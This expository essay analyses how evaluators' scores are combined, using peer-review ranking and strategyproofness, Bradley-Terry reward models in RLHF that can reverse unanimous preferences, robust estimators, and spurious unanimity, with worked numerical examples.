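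Linear functions are also restrictive. If reviewers think a paper with criteria scores of 1 and 2 is better than one with 2 and 1, a linear function must also put a paper with 2 and 3 ahead of one with 3 and 2. As the ICLR 2026 reviews showed, real recommendations needn't be a weighted sum of the criteria. Kitch and Shah's flexible method predicted Tripadvisor hotel ratings with 8% to 12% less error than linear regression. They estimated that the error in the mapping itself, excluding noise in individual ratings, was 54% to 69% lower. A linear function may therefore be good enough to predict ratings, but it is a poor description of what evaluators value.

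### When each reviewer sees only some papers

Barceló and colleagues assume that every reviewer reviews every paper. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic but say it doesn't matter because their main results are negative. It does matter for their positive result about consensus. Suppose Reviewers 1 and 2 see only *a*, and both give it a criterion score of 5 and a recommendation of 5. Reviewers 3 and 4 see only *b*, and both give it a criterion score of 6 and a recommendation of 1. A monotone function can't put *a* above *b*, so L(2,2) gives both papers a 3 and L(1,1) gives both a 1. L(1,1) therefore scores *a* four points below what both its reviewers recommended, even though they agree about everything.

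Partial reviewing causes problems for simple averages as well:

| | Reviewer 1 (harsh) | Reviewer 2 (harsh) | Reviewer 3 (lenient) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | 4 | not assigned | 4.5 |
| *b* | 4 | not assigned | 9 | 6.5 |

The only reviewer who read both papers prefers *a*, but *b* has the higher mean. As *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) points out, a constant bias shifts all of a reviewer's scores but doesn't change their ranking of the papers. If Reviewer 3's scores are more than four points too high relative to the others', *a* should be ahead.

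Every rule that satisfies the strict-dominance axiom puts *b* ahead, because *b*'s scores of 9 and 4 strictly permuted-dominate 5 and 4. Switching to another such rule therefore wouldn't help. The axiom is right if the reviewers share a scale, but it may be wrong if they don't.

There is good evidence that reviewers often don't use the scoring scale as instructed. In 2016, the AI conference NeurIPS asked its reviewers to reserve scores of 3 or better for the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave such a score, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Several algorithms are designed to correct for strict and lenient reviewers, but *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) reports that they haven't performed well in practice. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) adds that correcting individual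 reviewers can't by itself remove differences in standards between research areas.

ICML adopted another remedy in 2026. Authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and an algorithm adjusts the review scores to fit that order. This can't correct the comparison between *a* and *b* unless they share an author.

### Group and pairwise unanimity

A different approach is to rely only on comparisons that a single reviewer made. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, ask each reviewer to rank their assigned papers, and then combine these partial rankings into a ranking of all the papers. They define two conditions:

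- *Pairwise unanimity.* If at least one reviewer read both *a* and *b*, and everyone who read both prefers *a*, then *a* must rank higher.
- *Group unanimity.* Suppose we can split the papers into two sets so that every reviewer ranks the papers they read from the first set above those they read from the second. Then a paper in the first set must rank above a paper in the second whenever some reviewer read both.

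If every reviewer reviews every paper, pairwise unanimity is the weak Pareto axiom. It implies group unanimity. In the example with harsh and lenient reviewers, the mean violates both axioms, since *a* and *b* form the two sets.

Suppose three reviewers each read two of three papers. One prefers *a* to *b*, another prefers *b* to *c*, and the third prefers *c* to *a*. Pairwise unanimity requires *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which is impossible. Group unanimity requires nothing here, because every possible split contradicts at least one reviewer's preference.

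Both conditions can give one reviewer a lot of power. If ten reviewers scored *b* 9 and ten others scored *a* 4, a single reviewer who read both and slightly preferred *a* would still decide the order in a two-paper comparison. This is reasonable only if we think we can learn almost nothing by comparing scores from different reviewers.

Xu and colleagues prove that pairwise unanimity is impossible whenever there is a cycle of three or more papers in which each neighboring pair shares a reviewer, but no single reviewer read the whole cycle. Avoiding such cycles would severely restrict how papers could be assigned. If every reviewer reads six papers, any two reviewers must share no papers, exactly one, or all six. With 911 papers, the number submitted to ICLR in 2018, there could be at most 910/5 = 182 different sets of assigned papers. But three reviews per paper would require at least 456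 reviewers, so many of them would have to read identical sets.

### Protecting authors' own papers

Xu and colleagues require "strategyproofness", by which they mean that no reviewer can change the position of any paper with which they have a conflict of interest, such as their own submission. This differs from the condition defined earlier, so we can call it *conflict-strategyproofness*. A reviewer may still be able to pull other papers' positions closer to their own opinion.

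Their algorithm, Divide-and-Rank, satisfies both conflict-strategyproofness and group unanimity:

1. Divide the reviewers and papers into two groups with no conflicts between the groups.
2. Assign each group's papers to the other group's reviewers.
3. For each group of papers, draw an arrow from every paper to the next one in each reviewer's ranking. Papers that can reach each other by following arrows form a bundle.
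4. Rank the bundles in the direction of the arrows, and use any rule to rank the papers within each bundle.
5. Interleave the two rankings, using positions that depend only on the sizes of the groups.

Reviewers can't affect their own papers, because they review only the other group's papers and the interleaving doesn't depend on the reviews. The algorithm satisfies group unanimity because, if a split meets the condition, all the arrows between its two sets point the same way, so no bundle can contain papers from both.

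The algorithm needs enough reviewers in each group to review the other group's papers. If each reviewer reads at most six papers and each paper needs three reviews, neither group can have more than twice as many papers as the other group has reviewers.

ICLR 2017 could be divided this way under authorship conflicts, because its 489 papers and 1,417 authors formed 253 separate clusters. The largest contained 133 papers, but excluding the 50 most connected authors from reviewing reduced it to 18. For ICLR 2018, Xu and colleagues estimated how well reviewers' expertise matched their assigned papers by comparing the papers' text with the reviewers' own publications. Divide-and-Rank reduced the average match by 11%, about as much as dividing the conference at random. These tests included only authorship conflicts. Conflicts between colleagues at the same institution would connect more people,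 and ICLR 2026 had over 20 times as many submissions as ICLR 2018.

Interleaving is the algorithm's weakest point. If one group has most of the good papers, some of them will rank below worse papers from the other group. Xu and colleagues show that large errors are unlikely if the papers' true ranking is random and unrelated to the conflicts, and if the ranking within each group is correct. Even then, for 1,000 papers in two equal groups, their formula guarantees only that, with 95% probability, every paper is within about 291 places of its true position.

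### Which conditions are compatible

Xu and colleagues' negative results use *weak strategyproofness*, a much weaker requirement than conflict-strategyproofness. It requires only that for each reviewer there is at least one paper, not necessarily their own, whose position they can't change.

| Unanimity | Strategyproofness | Assignment of papers | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Conflict | Two groups with no conflicts between them and enough reviewers | Yes |
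| Group | Weak | Shared reviewers connect all the papers | Conjectured impossible |
| Pairwise | None | Some cycle of papers that no single reviewer covers | No |
| Pairwise | None | Everyone reviews everything | Yes |
| Pairwise | Weak | Everyone reviews everything | No |

The last result is easy to prove for two papers. If a reviewer can't change one paper's position, they can't change the other's either. Since this applies to every reviewer, the ranking is fixed whatever the reviews are, which violates unanimity.

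The conjecture matters most for conferences, because their assignments usually connect all the papers. Xu and colleagues prove it for a simple chain. In the smallest case, Reviewer 1 reads papers 1 and 2, Reviewer 2 reads papers 2 and 3, and Reviewer 3 reads papers 3 and 4:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 3 over 4 | 1234 |
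| Second case | 2 over 1 | 2 over 3 | 3 over 4 | 2134 or 2314 |
| Third case | 2 over 1 | 3 over 2 | 3 over 4 | 3421 or 3241 |
| Fourth case | 2 over 1 | 3 over 2 | 4 over 3 | 4321 |

Group unanimity determines the first and fourth rankings completely. In the second case, it also allows 2341, but weak strategyproofness rules this out because only Reviewer 1 has changed since the first case and 2341 would move all four papers. Comparing the third case with the fourth rules out 3214 in the same way. Only Reviewer 2 changes between the second case and the third, but all four papers move whichever of the remaining rankings we choose, so no rule can satisfy both conditions.

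## Learning a scoring function from annotators' comparisons

A conference only has to score papers that someone has reviewed, but a company that trains a language model also needs scores for answers that nobody has read. The company therefore shows people, called *annotators*, two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It then uses these comparisons to fit a *reward function*, which gives any answer a score, or *reward*. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers with high rewards. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

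Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, fitting one function to all their comparisons is a way of combining their opinions. The answers are the alternatives and the annotators are the evaluators. But the annotators give preferences rather than scores, so we can't check for permuted dominance directly. Researchers instead test whether the rewards respect unanimous preferences. This is the weak Pareto axiom, which they call "Pareto optimality" or "unanimity".

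### The Bradley-Terry loss

Developers usually fit the reward function with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The best-fitting function minimizes

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*))))

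The sum is over all the comparisons, where *w* is the answer the annotator preferred and *l* is the other one. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

Suppose there are only two answers and three of four annotators prefer *a*. The loss is smallest when *a* is log 3 ≈ 1.1 points ahead, because the model then predicts a 75% chance that an annotator prefers *a*. The rewards stay finite because the annotators disagree. If all four preferred *a*, a larger gap would always reduce the loss, so there would be no best gap.

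### Unrestricted rewards

Weak Pareto is easy to satisfy if the function can give each answer any reward, independently of the others. Suppose every annotator compares every pair of answers, and the loss has a minimum. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rewards at that minimum put the answers in the same order as the Borda rule, which ranks them by how many comparisons they win.

1. At the minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually has.
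2. The predicted number of wins rises with the answer's reward. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.
3. If every annotator prefers *a* to *b* and has consistent preferences, *a* beats every answer that *b* beats, and it also beats *b*. So *a* has more wins and a higher reward.

This procedure also satisfies a form of strict dominance. For each annotator, the Borda rule counts how many other answers *a* beats. It ranks answers by the mean of these counts, so it respects strict dominance between the lists of counts for the same reason that the mean does.

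In practice, annotators compare some pairs far more often than others. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that Bradley-Terry and similar models still satisfy a version of Pareto efficiency in this case. Their version applies only if *a* also has more wins and fewer losses than *b* against every third answer. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that this is too strict. If *a* won 99 of 100 comparisons with *x*, and *b* won 10,000 of 100,000, then *a* won a much larger share but has fewer wins, so the condition isn't met.

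But some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose *a* lost 10 of 11 comparisons with *x*, *b* won 10 of 11 comparisons with *x*, and the only annotator who compared *a* with *b* preferred *a*. The Bradley-Terry model puts *b* about 3.1 points ahead of *a*, and trusting the other 22 comparisons in this way is reasonable. The same problem arises when reviewers see only some of the papers.

### Linear rewards

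A function that gives every answer its own unrelated reward can't score a new answer. Real reward functions calculate rewards from *features*, which are numbers that describe an answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, a *linear* reward function:

*r*(*x*) = *θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ + … + *θ*_d*x*_d

The features *x*₁, …, *x*_d might come from an *embedding*, a language model's internal representation of the answer. Fitting the function means choosing the weights *θ*. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks answers by a linear function, with their own weights. They call this setting *linear social choice*.

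They prove that a linear function fitted this way can reverse a unanimous preference, even if every annotator compares every pair. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and every other convex loss that either is strictly convex or never falls as an error grows, except in trivial cases where giving every answer the same reward is already optimal.

### How a linear function reverses a unanimous preference

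Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a single annotator and three answers. In an illustrative case, the answers are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1). The annotator's own rewards are then 0.5 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.05 for *c*, so the annotator ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* third.

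Now suppose the weights must form a vector of length 1. The annotator's own weights, rescaled to this length, are (0.447, 0.894), but (0.998, 0.055) gives the smallest loss:

| Comparison | Gap with the annotator's weights | Loss | Gap with the best-fitting weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.45 | 0.494 | 1.00 | 0.314 |
| *a* over *c* | 0.40 | 0.512 | 1.09 | 0.289 |
| *c* over *b* | 0.04 | 0.671 | −0.09 | 0.741 |
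| Total | | 1.677 | | 1.344 |

The best-fitting weights put *b* above *c*, although the only annotator prefers *c*. Because *b* and *c* are close together, no weights of length 1 can make the gap between their scores large, so getting their order wrong adds little to the loss. Widening the gaps between *a* and the other two answers reduces the loss much more than ordering *b* and *c* correctly would. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget that goes to the comparisons that reduce the loss most.

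The example needs this limit because, without it, multiplying the annotator's weights by a large number would make all three losses almost zero. Ge and colleagues' theorem needs no such limit, because disagreement between annotators has the same effect. If some annotators prefer *a* to *b* and others prefer *b* to *a*, a very large gap between the scores of *a* and *b* produces a large loss, whichever score is higher.

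Ge and colleagues start with three answers that annotators disagree about, and then add a near-duplicate of each. Hollender and Kraiczy note that one duplicate is enough. For example, let Annotators 1 and 2 have weights of (1, 3), and let Annotator 3 have weights of (−1, 0):

| Answer | Features | Reward for Annotators 1 and 2 | Reward for Annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
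| *b* | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three annotators prefer *c′* to *c*, but the fitted weights are about (0.34, 0.19), which put *c* ahead. The annotators disagree about every other pair, and those comparisons almost completely determine the weights. The features of *c* and *c′* are too similar for their comparison to have much influence. (In Ge and colleagues' original proof, the weights they give for the majority would rank the duplicate *below* *c*, but other weights repair the argument.)

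The fitted weights are about 0.06 × (1, 3) − 0.27 × (−1, 0), so Annotator 3's opinion counts negatively. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the safe way to respect unanimous preferences is to add up the annotators' weights with a positive coefficient for each annotator. If every annotator's own reward function scores one answer above another, the sum does too, so weak Pareto holds for all answers, including new ones. But most annotators make too few comparisons for developers to learn their weights separately.

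The reversal in this example is very small. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard training objective, under which the ideal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(*β* × reward). They warn that a large *β*, which makes training follow the rewards more closely, can turn small errors in the rewards into large changes in behavior. Here, *β* would have to be about 290 for *c* to gain a factor of two over *c′*. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every reversal is this small, but these constructions depend on nearly identical answers.

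### Requiring unanimous preferences directly

Developers often replace each pair's votes with a single majority label before fitting the function. With unrestricted rewards, this leads to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. The Copeland rule satisfies weak Pareto, but Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, every rule that uses only majority labels can violate it. A 51% majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so the labels don't identify the unanimous preferences, which the rule must not reverse. The proof uses majority preferences that no linear function can match completely. For any pair the rule reverses, some group of annotators has the same majority preferences and is unanimous about that pair.

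Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that treats unanimous preferences separately, which they call *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*:

1. Consider only rankings that a linear function can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Of the answers that can come first in such a ranking, put the one with the most majority wins in first place.
3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking.

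In the example with *c′*, the answers *a*, *b*, *c′* and *c* have 3, 2, 1 and 0 majority wins. A linear function with weights (1, 3) produces exactly this order, so the rule selects it, and *c′* ranks above *c*.

Ge and colleagues' rule also satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, an axiom that standard linear fitting violates. The axiom requires a rule to select a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if a linear function can produce that ranking. The rule doesn't require complete rankings from the annotators, but it does require data on which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair. Developers can only estimate this when there are many annotators and each makes few comparisons.

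Assuming that each annotator's ranking is linear guarantees that the first step leaves at least one ranking, because any annotator's own ranking respects all the unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows how this can fail without that assumption. Suppose answers *a*, *b* and *c* have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear function can only rank them *c*, *b*, *a* or *a*, *b*, *c*, unless it gives them all the same reward. If every annotator thinks *b* is best, no linear function satisfies weak Pareto, and Ge and colleagues' rule has no ranking to choose from.

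### Polynomials and small neural networks

A natural response is to use a more flexible function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this isn't enough if the function's complexity is fixed in advance. For any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers for which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. The theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry loss and needs only two features and three annotators:

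1. Two annotators rank answers by the first feature and the third ranks them by the second feature.
2. The answers are in positions where the annotators disagree about every pair. There are so many answers that only one polynomial of the permitted degree can achieve the smallest possible loss. This polynomial is −*x*₁ − *x*₂, so it falls when both features rise.
3. Now add a copy of one answer with both features very slightly higher. All three annotators prefer the copy, but the best-fitting polynomial changes very little and ranks it lower.

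The construction uses 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any fixed set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any combination of rewards, so the argument for unrestricted rewards applies again. The theorem is therefore about functions that are simple relative to the number of answers they score.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks. Each network adds up a fixed number of functions that are flat on one side of a line and slope on the other. For each network size of two or more, weak Pareto can fail under some limit on the network's parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

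Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, as the evaluators. Unanimity among three principles is much more common than unanimity among hundreds of annotators, so weak Pareto would apply more often. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another could still get a lower reward.

### Adding more features

Giving a function more features also makes it more flexible, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this has a drawback. They divide the loss above the theoretical minimum into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when different answers have the same features, so the function can't distinguish them. The *agreement cost* arises when the annotators' combined preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can match.

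In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the only feature has the same value for the first and third answers, those two must get the same reward. Adding a feature that distinguishes them allows the function to give all three answers different rewards. But no rewards can match the preferences, because each answer's reward would have to be log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that of the next answer around the cycle.

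In both cases, the best reward function gives all three answers the same reward. The excess loss is about 0.06 per comparison either way, but with the second feature it counts as agreement cost instead of embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can make the overall fit worse. But a function need not depend on an extra feature, so adding one can't make the *best possible* fit worse. Any increase in the total must come from the fitting procedure or from an additional restriction on the function.

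These cycles also don't explain violations of weak Pareto. If each annotator has consistent preferences, their unanimous preferences can't form a cycle.

### Uniform comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy get their positive result by changing the data instead of the function. A linear function's fit depends on each comparison through the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. In the one-annotator example, the difference between *a* and *b* has a length of 1 and the difference between *b* and *c* only 0.14, so the fit favors the first comparison.

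Suppose instead that the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. If at least two annotators have weights that point in different directions, fitting a linear function with the Bradley-Terry loss then satisfies weak Pareto, even for pairs of new answers. The same holds for many other convex losses. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the data look the same from every direction, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the annotator's own weights. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss.
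2. Suppose the fitted weights reverse a unanimous preference. We can then turn them toward the direction that everyone prefers, without changing their length, in a way that brings them closer to *every* annotator's weights.
3. This would reduce everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

Uniform directions aren't enough if the differences between compared answers are longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which the lengths follow an ellipse. Developers can easily fix the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering all directions is much harder, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions and real answers don't spread evenly across them. Developers could give more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collect new ones, but Hollender and Kraiczy haven't yet estimated how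 many comparisons developers would need.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency still fails with uniform data, although Dong and colleagues describe this work as a way to enforce both that axiom and weak Pareto. Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether the axiom is desirable here. If annotators fall into two groups with different weights, it requires the function to adopt the weights of whichever group has 51% of the annotators, and to switch completely if 2% change sides.

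### Adding slack to a linear function

Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumptions about the annotators or the comparisons. They let each answer *a* have its own correction, or *slack*, *ε*ₐ, in addition to its linear reward. They then choose the weights and corrections that minimize the total slack Σ|*ε*ₐ|, subject to two conditions:

- For every required pair, the preferred answer's corrected reward is at least *η* higher, where *η* is a small fixed margin.
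- Every weight is between −1 and 1.

The required pairs include every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the method can keep without creating cycles. Finding corrected rewards that respect these pairs is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and it always has a solution. The corrected rewards therefore always satisfy weak Pareto.

Suppose the three answers *a*, *b* and *c* have features of 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. With a margin of 0.001, the smallest total slack is 0.0015. The weight is then 0.0005, which gives linear rewards of 0 for *a*, 0.0005 for *b* and 0.001 for *c*. Adding the slack of 0.0015 to *b*'s reward puts *b* first.

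Nasipuri and colleagues prove that, with *m* answers, the total slack is never more than *η* × ⌊*m*²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Some sets of preferences require at least half of this. We can reach the upper bound by setting all the weights to zero and spacing the answers *η* apart using slack alone. A small total therefore doesn't show that a linear function is nearly good enough, because it may only reflect a small margin.

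A new answer has no correction, so developers can use only the linear part to score it. Minimizing slack can make that part worse than necessary. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, a single annotator ranks four answers, and the weight with the least slack reverses four of the six preferences. Their second program therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the margin. Here it finds a weight that reverses only two preferences, but the total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95. The penalty can raise the total slack above the first bound, though the total slack has an upper limit however large the penalty is. Neither program guarantees that the linear part satisfies weak Pareto.

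### Measured violations

The impossibility theorems prove that reversals can happen, but they don't say how often. Nasipuri and colleagues measured this with data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial combined 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and described each statement with 768 features from a fixed embedding. The researchers compared their two programs with a linear function fitted using the Bradley-Terry loss, and removed all slack before counting the reversed pairs:

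| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All required pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in total violations, but the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% is 16.12 percentage points, or about 92% of the violations. Most of the violations were reversed majorities, which don't violate weak Pareto. The percentages imply that only about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Four statements form six pairs, so each trial had at most 3,000 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry function reversed at most about 17 unanimous preferences.

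A linear function didn't have to reverse most of these pairs, since the penalized program found one that reversed far fewer. But the researchers counted violations on the same pairs they used to fit the functions. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a program designed to avoid reversals can fit many of the pairs without learning anything that applies to new statements. The comparison also favors the new programs because they directly penalize errors on the required pairs, while minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss fits the share of annotators who prefer each answer. A fairer test would fit the functions on some questions and count the reversals on others.

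The 2.24% figure also applies only to linear functions on a fixed embedding. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers train the embedding together with the reward function, which makes the function much more flexible. Neither the theorems nor this experiment shows how often a function trained this way reverses a unanimous preference.

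## Deciding when dominance should not bind

The Bradley-Terry reward functions reversed unanimous preferences by accident, but a committee might also violate dominance on purpose because it distrusts the scores or the evaluators' reasons for agreeing. There are four arguments against even the weak-dominance axiom, and a more modest one against strictness alone.

### Scores with large errors

Suppose each paper has one true quality, and each score is that quality plus a random error. A standard way to combine the scores is the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the quality that would make the observed scores most probable. This estimate depends on how common large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate is the mean. *Cauchy* errors also cluster around zero, but large ones are much more common. With a scale of 1, a Cauchy error exceeds 5 points about 13% of the time,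 while a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 does so less than once in a million.

In this table, two reviewers give a paper a 5 and the third reviewer's score varies. Logistic errors, also with a scale of 1, exceed 5 points about 1.3% of the time.

| Third score | Normal errors (mean) | Logistic errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.26 |
| 7 | 5.67 | 5.62 | 5.22 |
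| 8 | 6.00 | 5.84 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 5.10 |

A paper with scores of 5, 5, 10 strictly dominates one with 5, 5, 6, but its estimate is lower under Cauchy errors. If its first two reviewers raised their scores to 5.05, its estimate would be 5.15, still below the other paper's, so this rule also violates weak Pareto.

As with the L(*p*,*q*) losses, the estimate settles where the pulls of the scores balance. The error distribution determines how the pull changes with the distance *u* between the score and the estimate:

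| Errors | Pull | As the distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | *u* | Keeps growing |
| Logistic | tanh(*u*/2) | Keeps growing, but levels off |
| Double exponential | 1 | Stays the same, which gives the median |
| Cauchy | 2*u*/(1 + *u*²) | Grows up to a distance of 1, then fades |

Under Cauchy errors, the estimate in the example peaks at 5.27, when the third score is 6.27. As the third score rises further, it is increasingly likely to be a mistake and has less influence on the estimate.

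If a score's pull on the estimate never weakens as the distance between them grows, raising a score can't lower the estimate. The pull has this property exactly when the error distribution is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. If the pull always grows with distance, as it does for normal and logistic errors, the estimate also satisfies the strict-dominance axiom.

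Statisticians also use estimators of this kind without assuming a particular error distribution. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) distinguishes *redescending* estimators, which add no further penalty once an error exceeds some distance, from non-redescending ones such as the median. Tukey's estimator, which is redescending, combines scores of 5, 5 and 6 into about 5.32 if its cutoff is 4 points, but combines 5, 5 and 10 into exactly 5, because the 10 is too far away to count. With Huber's estimator, a score's pull on the result grows with distance up to a cutoff and then stays constant, so raising a score never lowers the result.

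The same condition matters if the committee starts with a belief about the paper's quality and updates it using Bayes' rule. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that with independent, log-concave errors, a higher observation never lowers any quantile of the updated belief, such as its median, because it shifts probability from lower to higher possible qualities. The result covers one observation, but we can extend it to a panel by starting from the belief held after reading all the other scores.

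A. P. Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied the opposite case, in which an observation's effect disappears as it becomes more extreme. If a committee's prior belief follows a normal distribution and the errors in the scores are Cauchy, a sufficiently extreme score leaves the belief almost unchanged. If the prior belief has heavier tails and the errors are normal, the committee abandons its prior belief and trusts the score. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs of this kind of rejection but warn that the theory doesn't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

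Knowing the range of possible qualities isn't enough to rule out reversals, where a lower score is better news about quality than a higher one. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) proves that whenever quality is uncertain and bounded, some error distribution produces a reversal. For example, suppose half of all papers deserve a 3 and half deserve a 5, and a reviewer's score is exactly right 80% of the time, 3 points too high 10% of the time and 3 points too low 10% of the time. A paper that scores 6 must then deserve a 3, while a paper that scores 5 must deserve a 5.

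*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) explains that this can also make a stricter acceptance threshold counterproductive. In the example, papers that score at least 5 have an average quality of 4.8. If the conference raises the threshold to 6, the average falls to 4.

The best reply is that an author whose paper received 5, 5, 10 can legitimately complain that it would have done better if the third reviewer had liked it less. A statistician could answer that the aim is to find the best papers and that no author has a right to benefit from a typing error, but three scores can't show whether the 10 is a mistake or the judgment of the only reviewer who understood the paper. The Cauchy model also fits a scale from 0 to 10 poorly, because it gives a 6% chance of an error of more than 10 points.

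A committee can limit the influence of extreme scores without violating dominance. If errors are assumed to be logistic, the third reviewer can't raise the estimate above 6.10, however high their score, and clipping has a similar effect. The case for violating dominance is stronger when there is a long record of an evaluator's errors, as there might be for an automated scoring system. If a panel suspects a mistake, it can ask the reviewer about it.

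### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Evaluators can also agree on a ranking only because their disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbor. Some residents of the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to preserve that way of life and make it slightly easier. Each group would oppose the bridge if it held the other group's beliefs.

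Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that a preference alone isn't a reason for society to adopt it, so an observer has to look at the individuals' reasons. Here those reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle offers no way to decide between them. The observer might still support the bridge, but not simply because everyone else does.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a numerical example in which two gentlemen agree to a fatal duel:

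| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first man | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Value to the second man | −5 | 0 | 1 |

If each man thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, which is more than the 0 he gets by not fighting. Both therefore prefer to fight. But their beliefs can't both be right, and whoever wins, the two men's payoffs add up to −4.

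The same thing can happen with scores. Suppose two interviewers compare Candidate A, who might be bold or cautious, with Candidate B, who is known to be moderate:

| | Chance that A is bold | Value if bold | Value if cautious | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer 1 | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Interviewer 2 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Average belief and values | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

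Both interviewers score A three points higher than B, so every axiom with a strict conclusion ranks A above B. But if we average the interviewers' beliefs and values separately, B ranks higher.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Earlier results show that if people have different beliefs as well as different values, requiring society to respect every unanimous preference leads to dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarizes these results and extends them to more general preferences.

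Gilboa and colleagues avoid this with a *restricted Pareto condition*, which requires society to be indifferent between two alternatives only when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utility function are both weighted sums of the individuals', with the probability weights adding up to 1. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. The restricted condition doesn't forbid the duel, but under it the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel either.

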